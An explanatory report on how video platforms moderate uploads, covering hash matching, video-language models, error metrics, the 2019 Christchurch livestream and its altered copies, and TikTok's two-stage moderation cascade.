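# Content moderation with video-language models: failures, evasion and evaluation

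## How platforms moderate video and what a video-language model sees

Content moderation means checking what people post against a platform's written rules and removing, restricting or labelling whatever breaks them. On a video platform, the rules usually cover graphic violence, sexual material, the exploitation of children, extremism, harassment, dangerous stunts and some kinds of misinformation. A video is a violation if trained human reviewers judge that it breaks the rules. High-traffic platforms receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, according to *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by TikTok engineers. Software therefore makes most of the first decisions, and people handle doubtful cases, complaints and appeals.

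For years, moderation software was mainly a collection of classifiers, each of which scored a video against one rule or a short list of rules. Platforms have begun to add video-language models, which take frames from a video, often together with its speech and on-screen text, and produce text or a label. Their advantage for moderation is that they can relate what is on the screen to what someone is saying over it, which a detector for weapons or nudity cannot do. Published accuracy figures often measure only how well the models do this on everyday uploads, not whether they stay accurate when uploaders try to get past them.

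### From upload to appeal

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general that covers the second half of 2025, describes most of the path a video takes through moderation. Other platforms use the same main stages but differ in the details.

One early check is hash matching, which compares a compact fingerprint of the upload (a hash) with fingerprints of known violating material. For child sexual abuse material, TikTok uses lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives a simplified example in which software shrinks a picture, converts it to greyscale and divides it into a five-by-five grid. Each square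 brighter than the average becomes a 1 and each darker square a 0, and the resulting string of 25 digits is the hash. Real hashes are longer, but software compares them in the same way. It measures the distance between two hashes, for instance by counting the digits that differ, and declares a match if the distance is at most a limit ε. Raising ε catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that happen to look similar.

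Fingerprinting a video requires an extra decision about whether to hash the whole video or its individual frames. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the release of TMK+PDQF, a tool that makes one fixed-length hash for a whole video. A related method, vPDQ, hashes individual frames, so it can find a known clip inside a longer video. According to its documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, vPDQ's hashes grow with the length of the video, and lookups take more work.

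Hash matching still works well when ordinary handling changes a file's format, slightly reduces its quality or adds a small logo. It does not recognise subject matter. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. New footage is not in any database, so even very harmful footage passes this check unless it happens to resemble a listed item.

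Automated classification is meant to catch violations that are not on any list. TikTok runs it before a video goes live, on images, audio, titles, descriptions and keywords. Some of its models detect objects such as weapons or hate symbols, others compare sounds with a bank of past violations, and others process the text. If they find nothing, the video goes up. If they find a probable violation, the system either removes the video or holds it for human review, depending on how confident the result is. TikTok reserves automatic removal for what it calls clear-cut cases, and gives nudity and youth safety as examples. Even so, Gatchalian (2025), in *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users*, reported for the broadcaster ABS-CBN that TikTok flagged 1.6 million videos a day and that its systems removed 85 percent of them before any moderator was involved, which would leave about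 240,000 a day.

Classifiers can recognise a kind of thing in footage they have never processed. They are weaker when the violation depends on how things relate to each other. Wang and colleagues cite subtle misinformation and suggestive imagery as examples that the usual models often miss.

Human reviewers can weigh that context. They may know the slang, recognise the satire, or tell a news report about an attack from a celebration of it. At TikTok, software marks the frames where a possible violation appears, and specialised misinformation teams can consult claims that outside fact-checkers have already examined. Reviewers' main limitation is that they see only the videos sent to them. A video reaches them because a classifier flagged it, a user reported it, or it became popular. TikTok's systems, for example, may send a video with many views back for another check. Reviewers may never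 see a violating video that has few views and that no classifier or user has flagged.

The last stage is the appeal. An uploader can ask the platform to reconsider a removal or restriction, and a moderator decides whether to restore the video. Appeals correct only mistaken removals and restrictions, so the platform depends on user reports and its own later checks to find violations it missed.

A smaller company can run the same sequence with less automation. Yelp, the review site, described its pipeline on its engineering blog in 2024. Yelp automatically discards any upload that matches a video it has already removed. A classifier scores the rest, and a high score hides the video until a member of staff removes or restores it. Relying on staff for this decision is easier when few videos need removing, and Yelp says its users very rarely post such material.

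### Inside a video-language model

*Static or Dynamic* (2025), a paper on efficient video processing, divides the design shared by most video-language models into three steps. The system samples frames from the video, encodes them as numbers that a language model can process, and passes those numbers to the language model along with some text.

**Frame sampling** means choosing a limited number of still frames from a video. By default, Google's Gemini models sample one frame a second, according to the developer guide *Video understanding*, so they receive 60 of the 1,800 frames in a one-minute clip recorded at 30 frames a second. *WIRE* (2026), a paper that compares several models, lists settings from 16 frames per video for one model to 512 for another, with 32 for the openly available LLaVA-Video. The model in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) trained on video sampled at 1 to 16 frames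 a second, depending on the amount of motion, but the released version defaults to one frame a second and at most 256 frames, enough to cover four minutes and sixteen seconds. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at one frame a second, and an event that falls wholly between two sampled frames does not reach the visual part of the model.

The **vision encoder** is a neural network that divides each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its appearance. Even a short video produces thousands of vectors. In *xGen-MM-Vid (BLIP-3-Video)* (2024), an early attempt to reduce that number, the encoder produces 729 vectors per frame, or 5,832 for eight frames.

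Each vector that goes on to the language model counts as a token, the unit in which such models process text. Every token takes computing time, so the next step is **compression**. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, merges each block of two by two vectors into one token, which cuts the number to a quarter. *xGen-MM-Vid (BLIP-3-Video)* went much further, reducing its 5,832 vectors first to 1,024 and then to between 16 and 128 tokens for the entire video. That may be enough to answer what a clip is broadly about, but a moderator may need to read the small print on a package in one corner of one frame, which is harder to preserve.

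According to Google, Gemini uses 258 tokens for each frame at the higher resolution and 66 at the lower, plus 32 tokens for each second of audio. At one frame per second, a one-minute clip comes to 17,400 tokens at the higher setting and 5,880 at the lower, plus a small amount for metadata. Google says the higher setting helps with fine text and small details but slows processing. The detail available to a model can also depend on the video's length. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes a mode in which the total pixel limit grows with a video's duration up to 2,048 seconds, about 34 minutes, and then stays fixed. Beyond that point, longer videos have fewer pixels available per second.

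Compression usually accompanies **projection**, in which a small network converts the visual vectors into the same numerical format as the language model's word tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a first training stage in which the developers adjust only this network, on pictures paired with captions and text, and leave the vision encoder and language model unchanged. The developers also put a written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of visual tokens. Without such a marker, the language model would have little indication of how far apart in time the pictures were.

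The system then **joins** everything into one sequence. In the notation of *Static or Dynamic*, the input is

T = [Tᵢ, Tᵥ, T_q],

where Tᵢ stands for the tokens of the general instructions, Tᵥ for those of the video and T_q for those of the particular question. In moderation the text part can be substantial. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UNIVID*, a paper from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, print the template for one of their models: beside the frames it has slots for the region, the title, the user's nickname and profile text, a transcript of the speech, and the words that a text-recognition program has read off the screen. Gemini takes the audio itself as tokens. The difference matters for some violations, because a transcript keeps the words and drops the scream or the gunshot. Errors by the speech or text recogniser also pass straight into the input, where the language model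 has only the frames to set against them.

The last component is the **language model**, which computes a probability for each possible next token given everything before it. Engineers use this in two ways. For a label, Wang and colleagues train the model to answer a question about the rules with a single token, "Yes" or "No". They take the raw scores for the two answers, ℓ_Y and ℓ_N, and convert them into a probability:

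p_Y = e^(ℓ_Y) / (e^(ℓ_Y) + e^(ℓ_N)).

If the raw scores were 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", p_Y would be about 0.82, and the platform could use that number as it would any older classifier's score. For a description, the model keeps producing tokens until the caption is complete, and a person or another program judges the caption against the rules. A caption gives a reviewer something to check, but it is still generated text and can leave out the one detail that made the video a violation or include something that never happened.

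*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026), published in September 2026, announced an alternative to fixed sampling. In this mode, the model itself requests stretches of video, audio or transcript and can ask for a faster frame rate where something seems worth a closer check. By Google's own figures, the mode uses up to 88 percent fewer tokens and improves accuracy by up to 7 percent on general video benchmarks, with the largest savings on long recordings. Google still recommends the fixed rate for short clips in which every frame matters, and many moderation systems mostly handle short clips.

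Yelp's 2024 system, which works like an older classifier, also samples frames and runs a neural network on them. The network, an extension of one Yelp built for photographs, scores each frame separately for a fixed list of categories, and the system then combines the scores. It cannot process speech or take a new rule in words. A classifier for a single rule is narrower still. It outputs one number, and changing the rule generally requires new labelled examples and more training. Yang and colleagues counted more than 1,000 such models for separate policies at ByteDance and aimed to replace them with one.

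The older design uses little enough compute to run on every upload, and it works reliably on explicit, well-defined material. When Wang and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf multimodal language model on TikTok's data, it did worse than the existing kind of classifier and outperformed it only after training on moderation examples. Many deployments use both designs in a cascade, where a model that needs little compute selects the videos that a more compute-intensive one examines.

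### Measuring what gets caught

Whichever model scores a video, the platform has to choose a threshold score above which it removes the video or sends it for further review. It can set more than one, such as a high threshold for automatic removal and a lower one for human review. Lowering a threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted videos.

Two standard measures are recall, the share of all violations that the system catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of permitted videos that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are violations. Leakage refers to violations that the system misses and viewers can see.

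Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 0.5 percent are violations, and runs a system with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Permitted videos | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,500 divided by 14,450, or about 31 percent. More than two of every three flags are wrong, because 1 percent of a very large group outnumbers 90 percent of a very small one. In general, if π is the share of uploads that are violations, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

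precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The formula also shows that, in this example, reducing false positives would improve precision more than raising recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 33 percent, while a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would raise it to 82 percent. On a test set split evenly between violations and permitted videos, the same system would have a precision of 99 percent. A precision figure therefore means little to a platform unless the test had roughly the platform's own mix of videos, or the published details are sufficient to recalculate the figure for that mix.

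The harm from the 9,950 wrong flags depends on what the platform does with flagged videos. If people review every flag, the wrong ones mostly waste reviewers' time. If the system removes flagged videos automatically, it wrongly removes 9,950 of every million uploads. At the same rates, a platform with 100 million uploads a day would wrongly remove nearly a million videos daily.

Yang and colleagues weight leakage by views because a plain count of videos can mislead. If 499 of the 500 videos counted as leakage in the example had 100 views each and the last had a million, that single video would account for 95 percent of the exposure.

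Recall is the hardest of these quantities to establish because it requires an estimate of the violations that nobody flagged. A platform can have reviewers label a random sample of unflagged videos, but in the example only about one in 2,000 of these is a violation. A sample of 10,000 would contain around five violations, and could easily contain two or nine by chance. Published removal statistics do not measure recall either. TikTok reports that over 96 percent of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. This percentage shows how quickly the systems acted on the videos they caught, and a system that caught only one violation in ten could have the same percentage.

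### Three kinds of failure

A missed violation or a wrongful removal can come about in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which it was.

**An error on an ordinary video** is a wrong result on an upload that nobody designed to fool the system. The system may miss harmful content, for example when the classifier mistakes a real fight for a film scene, or flag harmless content, for example when two unrelated pictures happen to produce the same hash. The platform can estimate the rate of these errors with a static test, which uses a fixed set of labelled videos that doesn't change in response to the model's decisions. The estimate holds as long as uploads keep resembling the test set.

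**An error caused by deliberate evasion** happens when someone changes or presents a violating video so that automated moderation passes it. The rate of such errors depends on who is trying, how many attempts they can make and what they learn from each decision, so a static test captures at most the tricks its makers already knew. An adaptive test, in which authorised testers see the system's decisions and revise their attempts within a stated budget, comes closer to measuring this rate. Ofcom also treated intentional exploitation of hash matching separately from the method's natural errors. It noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated such exploits in the laboratory, but that evidence of how well they would work at scale was lacking. It can be hard to tell from a single file whether evasion was intended, because someone may crop and caption a clip to hide it from a filter or only to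 make it look better.

**A failure of the system around the model** can occur even when the model would have been right, so a better model would not fix it. A hash database may be unavailable or incomplete, or may contain entries that don't belong there. The first model in a cascade may fail to forward a video to the second. A correct flag may wait in a review queue while more people watch the video, or a reviewer may overrule it.

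One upload can involve more than one kind of failure. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes how TikTok penalised the British fact-checking charity under its misinformation rules for a video meant to expose false claims. Full Fact appealed, and TikTok upheld its decision without what the charity considered a meaningful explanation. After Full Fact published its account, TikTok confirmed that it had reinstated the video following a "moderation error", according to an update of 7 April 2026. The original penalty was an error on an ordinary video, and the surrounding system then failed at the appeal stage, which exists to catch such errors. Full Fact had asked whether a human moderator reviewed the video at any point, and the phrase "moderation error" does not answer that question.

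## The Christchurch livestream of 2019 and its altered copies

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live from a camera on his helmet. Facebook's classifiers did not flag the broadcast. The company then used hash matching to block copies of the video. This stopped most of the copies it found, but about 300,000 reached the site in the first day. The attack predates the use of video-language models in moderation, but it exposed weaknesses in both older automated checks. Classifiers had few examples of such rare violence to train on, and hash matching missed some altered copies of a known video.

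### Seventeen minutes of broadcast

New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack put the start of the stream at 1.33 pm. The first seven minutes showed the gunman driving and preparing. He opened fire at 1.40, the police received the first emergency call at 1.41, and the stream stopped at 1.51, just before he reached the second mosque. Facebook's deputy general counsel, Chris Sonderby, reported in *Update on New Zealand* (2019) that a user first complained 29 minutes after the video started and 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Those figures imply a 17-minute broadcast and a first complaint at about 2.02 pm. The commission's times imply 18 minutes, a difference probably due to rounding.

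The stream had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 by the time Facebook removed it. Sonderby said the company removed it within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, but he did not say when the police contacted it, so his statement does not show how long the recording stayed up.

In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of product management, described a second problem, in how the company handled user reports. Facebook prioritized reports about streams still in progress, but prioritized those about recently ended streams only if the user reported a suicide. A better classifier would not have changed this rule. The first report about the Christchurch video and several later ones gave other reasons, so Facebook handled them under different procedures.

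The classifier also failed. Rosen explained that such a system needs many thousands of examples of whatever it is meant to detect. Facebook had enough examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence in general, but very few of attacks filmed by the attacker. Neil Potts, the company's public policy director, told British lawmakers that Facebook had not seen first-person terrorist footage before, according to Fortune's *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting* (2019). Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* cites an internal Facebook review from June 2019, which the former employee Frances Haugen later disclosed. It shows that the classifier processed the stream but gave it a relatively low score for graphic violence.

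A lower threshold might have caught the livestream, but Rosen pointed out that livestreamed video games can look much like a real shooting, and that thousands of false alarms could keep reviewers from finding the one stream that needed an emergency response. Facebook had millions of live broadcasts a day. Suppose there were two million, one of which showed an attack, and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless stream in every thousand. Reviewers would then have to find the attack among about 2,000 false alarms.

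Scarce examples also make such a classifier hard to test. If a company has only five independent recordings of this kind, a classifier with a true recall of 55 percent would still catch all five about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is roughly 0.05. A perfect score on five recordings therefore cannot rule out a classifier that misses almost half of such attacks.

### Why the copies stopped matching

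Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook removed the original and hashed it so that its systems could automatically remove videos that looked similar. In the first 24 hours the company removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million at upload and taking down the other 300,000 or so after users had posted them.

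Of the copies that Facebook removed, it therefore blocked about 80 percent at upload. This is not the system's recall, because the total excludes copies that Facebook failed to find. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2020) identified eight versions still on Facebook a year after the attack, all apparently there since shortly after it. Facebook's two statements also omit the number of views for the 300,000 copies that got through. The figure of 4,000 views covers only the original, so the leakage weighted by views, which would come closest to measuring the public's exposure, remains unknown.

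A copy escapes hash matching when the distance between its hash and the stored one exceeds the platform's limit, ε. A slight change to the picture usually moves the hash only slightly, but a larger change, or several small ones together, can push the distance above ε even though a viewer would still recognise the footage. Raising ε would catch more of these copies, but it would also cause more unrelated videos to match by chance, and almost all uploads are unrelated to the attack.

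The alternative is to store the hash of each altered version as it turns up. With n stored hashes, h₁ to hₙ, an upload with hash h matches if its distance d from any of them is at most ε:

min d(hᵢ, h) ≤ ε, for i = 1, …, n.

The hash of each stored version also matches close variants, so the system can catch more copies as the number of stored versions grows. But a reviewer, a user or another system has to find the first copy of each new version before its hash can block the rest. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

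Only some of the copies were attempts to evade detection. Rosen described a core group who kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection, and a much larger group who unintentionally made matching harder, for example by filming a television news report with a phone. Some wanted to promote the killer, some were curious, and others wanted to condemn him. Facebook did not say how many of the 300,000 copies came from each group, so the figure does not show how often deliberate evasion succeeded.

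Rosen contrasted this with official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, against which Facebook's matching had worked well. Mainstream broadcasters do not rebroadcast this propaganda and few ordinary users share it, so presumably fewer altered versions arise. In the Christchurch case, Facebook made matching easier to apply by banning every showing of the footage, including excerpts in news reports. It could then act on a match without judging why someone had posted it.

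Facebook also used an experimental tool that compared soundtracks. It could find a copy whose picture had changed too much for visual matching, as long as the sound had stayed the same. Like visual matching, it required the original recording.

### Shared fingerprints, new training footage and crisis protocols

The video also reached Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, where Facebook's hashes could help only if Facebook shared them. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, already ran a database for members to exchange hashes. At first the database covered only images and videos from groups and individuals on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS. In 2019 GIFCT widened it to include footage that attackers stream or record, and Facebook contributed more than 800 versions of the Christchurch video.

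By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, 79,000 of them videos, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). The Christchurch label covered 90,772 of the hashes. Because the database has about six hashes for each distinct item and includes still images, that figure is not a count of versions of the video.

The database helps only the platforms that use it, and each member decides what to do about a match. X (formerly Twitter), one of GIFCT's four founders, left in 2025. TikTok joined the same year, but GIFCT does not list it among the members that had connected to the database or were connecting to it. Of the three other platforms where the Royal Commission says the video appeared, only YouTube is on that list.

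The entries also get little outside checking. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2 percent of the hashes, though most of it agreed with the labels. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, which protects privacy and avoids spreading the footage, but a company that receives a hash cannot inspect the video unless it has its own copy. Some members later delete hashes because they no longer hold the original files.

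Gizmodo, describing the internal review, reported that Facebook responded to the shortage of training examples by assembling footage from police body cameras, the military, recreational shooting and simulations, and using it to train a detector for first-person shootings. According to the review, Facebook's systems had previously been able to detect violations only after five minutes of broadcast, and the new tools could flag a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

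In the Christchurch failure, the low score mattered more than a five-minute delay would have. Whether the five minutes ran from the start of the broadcast or from the first shot, there would still have been time to flag the stream before it ended. If the newer figure of 12 seconds runs from the first shot, a correct flag would have come almost 11 minutes before the end. But Gizmodo reports neither recall nor a false-positive rate for the new detector, and the speed of a flag means little without them. Gizmodo also lists later failures, including two shootings that Facebook's systems did not flag and a bomb threat that stayed live for hours.

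Facebook also let users report violence or terrorism on a stream with one click, and it began suspending anyone who posted especially serious violations from Facebook Live for 30 days. Previously, users could lose access to Facebook Live only for violations they committed during a livestream.

GIFCT set up what is now its Incident Response Framework to help companies cooperate. The first version had a single procedure, the Content Incident Protocol, which was modelled on the response to Christchurch, according to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*. In September 2025 GIFCT replaced it and two later procedures with three new ones. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers footage made by an attacker. A Digital Footprint Incident covers an attacker who had a significant online presence but made no footage, and an Incident Advisory covers events that are still unclear or have no obvious end.

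GIFCT activated the framework 14 times in 2025, bringing the total since 2019 to 35. It opened the database to footage from the attack in only two of the 14 cases, in Finland and Russia. The pace then rose sharply. GIFCT's *News & Updates* lists six Perpetrator Content Incidents between 14 September and 21 October 2026, whereas GIFCT had enabled hash sharing for only 13 attacks from 2019 to the end of 2025. The increase could reflect more filmed attacks, a greater readiness to activate the revised procedure, or both, and the count alone is not enough to tell.

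The protocol starts only once there is material to share. GIFCT (2026) reports that footage was already circulating when it activated the protocol for an attack in San Diego in May 2026. The organisation's board must also formally decide to activate it. The protocol can limit how far copies spread, but each platform must handle the original broadcast without it.

### What a video-language model would have changed

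A video-language model might have recognised the Christchurch attack without a stored copy of the video or thousands of similar recordings to train on. Its general training covers weapons, buildings and people running away, and it can relate these to speech and text. Before the first shot, the gunman posted links to a manifesto on his Facebook page at 1.26 pm, and at 1.36 he turned the camera on himself and addressed his audience. A classifier for graphic violence would have found little to detect in those minutes, but a model that also received the speech and the text of the page might have given reviewers an earlier warning.

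Such clues are easy to pick out in hindsight, but running a current model on the Christchurch recording would not settle the matter. The attack is so widely described that the model may well have been trained on accounts of it. A fairer test would use attacks that the model could not have learned about, but few exist. General training may not be enough either. The TikTok engineers' off-the-shelf model did worse than their existing classifier until they trained it on moderation examples, which are still scarce for attacks like this one.

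The model would also have to distinguish real shootings from games with a false-positive rate far below one in a thousand. With two million streams a day, a rate of one in 100,000 would produce 20 false alarms daily, which a team of reviewers could handle.

Then there is the cost of watching. At the lower of the two resolutions that Google describes for Gemini, a 17-minute stream comes to about 100,000 tokens. A million such streams would come to 100 billion tokens a day. A platform could save money by examining only part of each stream. If it processes w seconds out of every T, it pays roughly w/T of the full cost, but an attack that begins just after one check may go unnoticed for

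T + c + q,

where c is the computing time and q the wait for a human reviewer. Checking ten seconds of every minute would reduce the cost to a sixth and could add a minute's delay before the model had a full sample to process. The wait q could grow much longer if many harmful streams arrived at once, as happened when attackers flooded the Chinese platform Kuaishou in December 2025. Automatic removal would eliminate q, but the platform would then cut off harmless streams whenever the model was wrong.

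Even a fast and correct decision to stop the livestream would come after viewers had seen some of the footage, and one viewer who records it is enough to start the copying. A video-language model could help identify copies where hashes fail, since a phone recording of a television screen still shows the same attack. But the platform does not know in advance which of the uploads that match nothing in its database are altered copies, so it must either run the larger model on all of them or find a less compute-intensive way to choose which ones to check.

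## TikTok's cascade: a small model decides what the large one checks

TikTok uses a small model to filter uploads so that it doesn't have to run a large one on every video. Wang and colleagues presented this two-stage cascade in the industry track of the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2025 meeting. The small model, which they call the router, compares each upload with a bank of known high-risk videos and drops 97.5 percent of traffic. A fine-tuned video-language model, the ranker, scores the remaining 2.5 percent. Another classifier or a user report may still bring a dropped video to a reviewer.

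In a live trial, the cascade led TikTok to act on many more videos, and more of its actions were correct. Nobody outside the company can tell how many violations the router drops, because Wang and colleagues tested the ranker only on videos the router had forwarded.

### Choosing what to forward

The router compares uploads with stored examples and is meant to find new footage that breaks the rules in a similar way. Hash matching also uses stored examples, but it finds only copies. The router relies on an embedding model, a neural network that turns a whole video into one vector. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which TikTok also uses separately against fast-moving trends.

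They trained their embedding models on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels. For each video i in a training batch, with vector zᵢ, the training process tries to reduce the loss

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ log [ e^(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σ e^(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ].

The outer sum runs over P(i), the videos p in the batch that have the same label as i, and the inner sum runs over every video a in the batch except i. The loss is small when zᵢ lies close to the vectors of videos with the same label and far from the rest. Two videos that look alike but have different labels should therefore end up with vectors that are far apart. The constant τ controls how strongly the closest vectors dominate.

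The stored examples are called seeds. Liang and colleagues give an upload with vector z the score

max cos(z, sₖ), for k = 1, …, K,

where s₁ to s_K are the seed vectors and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system acts on the video, which in the cascade means forwarding it to the ranker. Some seeds come from a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups of similar videos, and moderators choose others by hand. Adding a seed requires no retraining, so TikTok can respond to a new trend within a day, compared with an average of five days for a classifier. Wang and colleagues say the router needs no labelled data. That may be true of adding seeds, but not of an embedding model trained on 230 million labelled videos.

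A violation that resembles no seed gets a low score, however blatant it is. An uploader can also avoid the ranker by altering a violating video enough to lower its similarity to the seeds, even if the ranker would have recognised the altered version.

### Turning "Yes" and "No" into a score

The ranker is a version of LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, with a seven-billion-parameter language model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 300,000 samples, split equally among general questions about pictures, video captions and moderation decisions. They drew the moderation samples from the same mix of videos that the router forwards.

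The earlier formula for p_Y, the probability that the ranker answers "Yes", can also be written as

p_Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ℓ_Y − ℓ_N))),

so only the gap between the two raw scores matters. The platform then chooses a threshold t and acts if p_Y ≥ t, which is the same as requiring

ℓ_Y − ℓ_N ≥ ln(t / (1 − t)).

At a threshold of 0.5, the required gap is zero, so the system follows the more likely answer. At 0.9, the gap must be at least 2.2. The system would act on a video with a gap of 1.5 at the 0.5 threshold but not at 0.9.

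The technique predates TikTok's system. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) used the probability of "Yes" in the same way and found that it correlated well with the average rating from human reviewers. Google's image moderator, described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), also produces such a score. Choosing the best threshold made it only slightly more accurate than taking the more likely answer. The main benefit of the score is that each platform can set its own threshold.

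A platform has to set its threshold by checking scores against labelled videos, because a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90 percent of videos with that score are violations. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine text-moderation models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident.

Adjusting the threshold may not be enough when the rules become stricter or looser. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a separate threshold for each of three levels of strictness, again for text. One leading model still did 19.2 percent worse under the loose rules than under the strict ones. Its scores apparently separated harmful from harmless text better than they ranked degrees of harm.

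### What the tests measured

For the offline test, Wang and colleagues had annotators label a random sample of 50,000 videos from the router's output. They report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), at the threshold that maximizes it. They also report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted video.

| Model | ROC-AUC (%) | Best F1 (%) |
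|---|---|---|
| Older multimodal classifier | 65.31 | 36.81 |
| LLaVA without moderation training | 58.59 | 31.32 |
| LLaVA with caption training only | 65.88 | 36.71 |
| Best fine-tuned LLaVA | 87.68 | 61.29 |

The fine-tuned model's F1 is 66.5 percent higher than the older classifier's, and Wang and colleagues say the new model needed only 2 percent as much human-labelled data. Part of the gain may come from training on the same mix of videos as the test set. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the older classifier had that advantage.

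An F1 of about 61 still leaves many errors. It could mean that precision and recall were both 61 percent, or that precision was 80 percent and recall only 50 percent.

The published figures also limit how common violations could have been in the test. If a share π of the videos are violations, a system that flags everything has perfect recall, a precision of π and an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). Any model's best F1 must be at least that high, because its threshold can be set to flag everything. The untrained LLaVA's best F1 was 31.32 percent, so at most about 19 percent of the forwarded videos were violations.

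Wang and colleagues also compared several ways of wording the question. Asking separately about the specific issue and the overall decision worked best. Adding a definition of the issue slightly lowered F1, to 60.84. They suspect the longer prompt confused the model. The ranker had apparently learned the rules mainly from labelled examples, so a platform could not rely on rewriting a definition to change the ranker's decisions.

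The live trial compared moderation with and without the cascade on 12 issues. With the cascade, the number of actions rose by an average of 41.27 percent, ranging from 22 to 66 percent across issues, and precision improved by 19.16 percent. Wang and colleagues do not give the precision before the change or say whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points.

Suppose it is relative, and that the old system took 1,000 actions, 60 percent of them correct. The new one would take 1,413 actions, 71.5 percent of them correct. Correct actions would rise from 600 to 1,010, while wrong ones would barely change, from 400 to 403. Recall would be 68 percent higher, but that could mean a rise from 30 to 50 percent or from 10 to 17 percent. The trial is better evidence than the offline test that the cascade helps on real traffic, but it does not show how many violations remain.

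The reported compute cost, 1.5 percent of running the large model on everything, is hard to reconcile with the share of videos forwarded. If the router costs c_r per video and the ranker c_m, the cascade's relative cost should be

c_r/c_m + 0.025,

which is at least 2.5 percent even if the router is free. The forwarded videos may be cheaper to process than average, or the two figures may come from different measurements. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, though the saving is very large on either figure.

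### The recall of a chain

A cascade catches a violation only if the router forwards it and the ranker then flags it. Its recall is therefore

system recall = router recall × ranker recall,

where ranker recall is the share of *forwarded* violations that the ranker flags. With an assumed router recall of 80 percent and ranker recall of 90 percent, system recall is 0.80 × 0.90, or 72 percent. For a million uploads, of which 0.5 percent are violations, the numbers would look like this:

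| Stage | Videos | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| All uploads | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Router drops | 975,000 | 1,000 |
| Router forwards | 25,000 | 4,000 |
| Ranker flags | – | 3,600 |
| Ranker misses | – | 400 |

A test on the 25,000 forwarded videos would show 90 percent recall, because it would leave out the 1,000 violations that were not forwarded. Even a perfect ranker could raise the system's recall only to 80 percent.

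Medical researchers call a similar problem partial verification bias. As *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains, patients with a positive screening result are more likely to get the definitive test, and leaving out everyone else makes the screening look more sensitive than it is. (Sensitivity is the medical term for recall.)

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Counting only biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But if the biopsied patients are typical of all patients with the same scan result, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer,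 so the scan found 57 percent of cancers. In TikTok's offline test, nobody checked the dropped videos, so even this correction is impossible.

Wang and colleagues claim that the router keeps "high recall", but they give no figure and list missed detection by the router among the system's limitations. The best direct evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested similarity search on three live trends of 120 to 225 videos each. The search found between 95.8 and 100 percent of the videos, while the existing classifier found about 2 percent or less. But TikTok already knew of these trends and had seeds for them, so the result is little evidence of how well the search finds violations that resemble no seed. The feedback system that adjusts the seeds tracks precision, which can stay high while the router misses whole categories.

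ByteDance's later system is built around UNIVID, a model that describes a video before another model judges it. Yang and colleagues report a simulated recall of 78.2 percent for the system's first stage, up from 72.3 percent without UNIVID. The 80 percent recall assumed above is therefore not unusually pessimistic.

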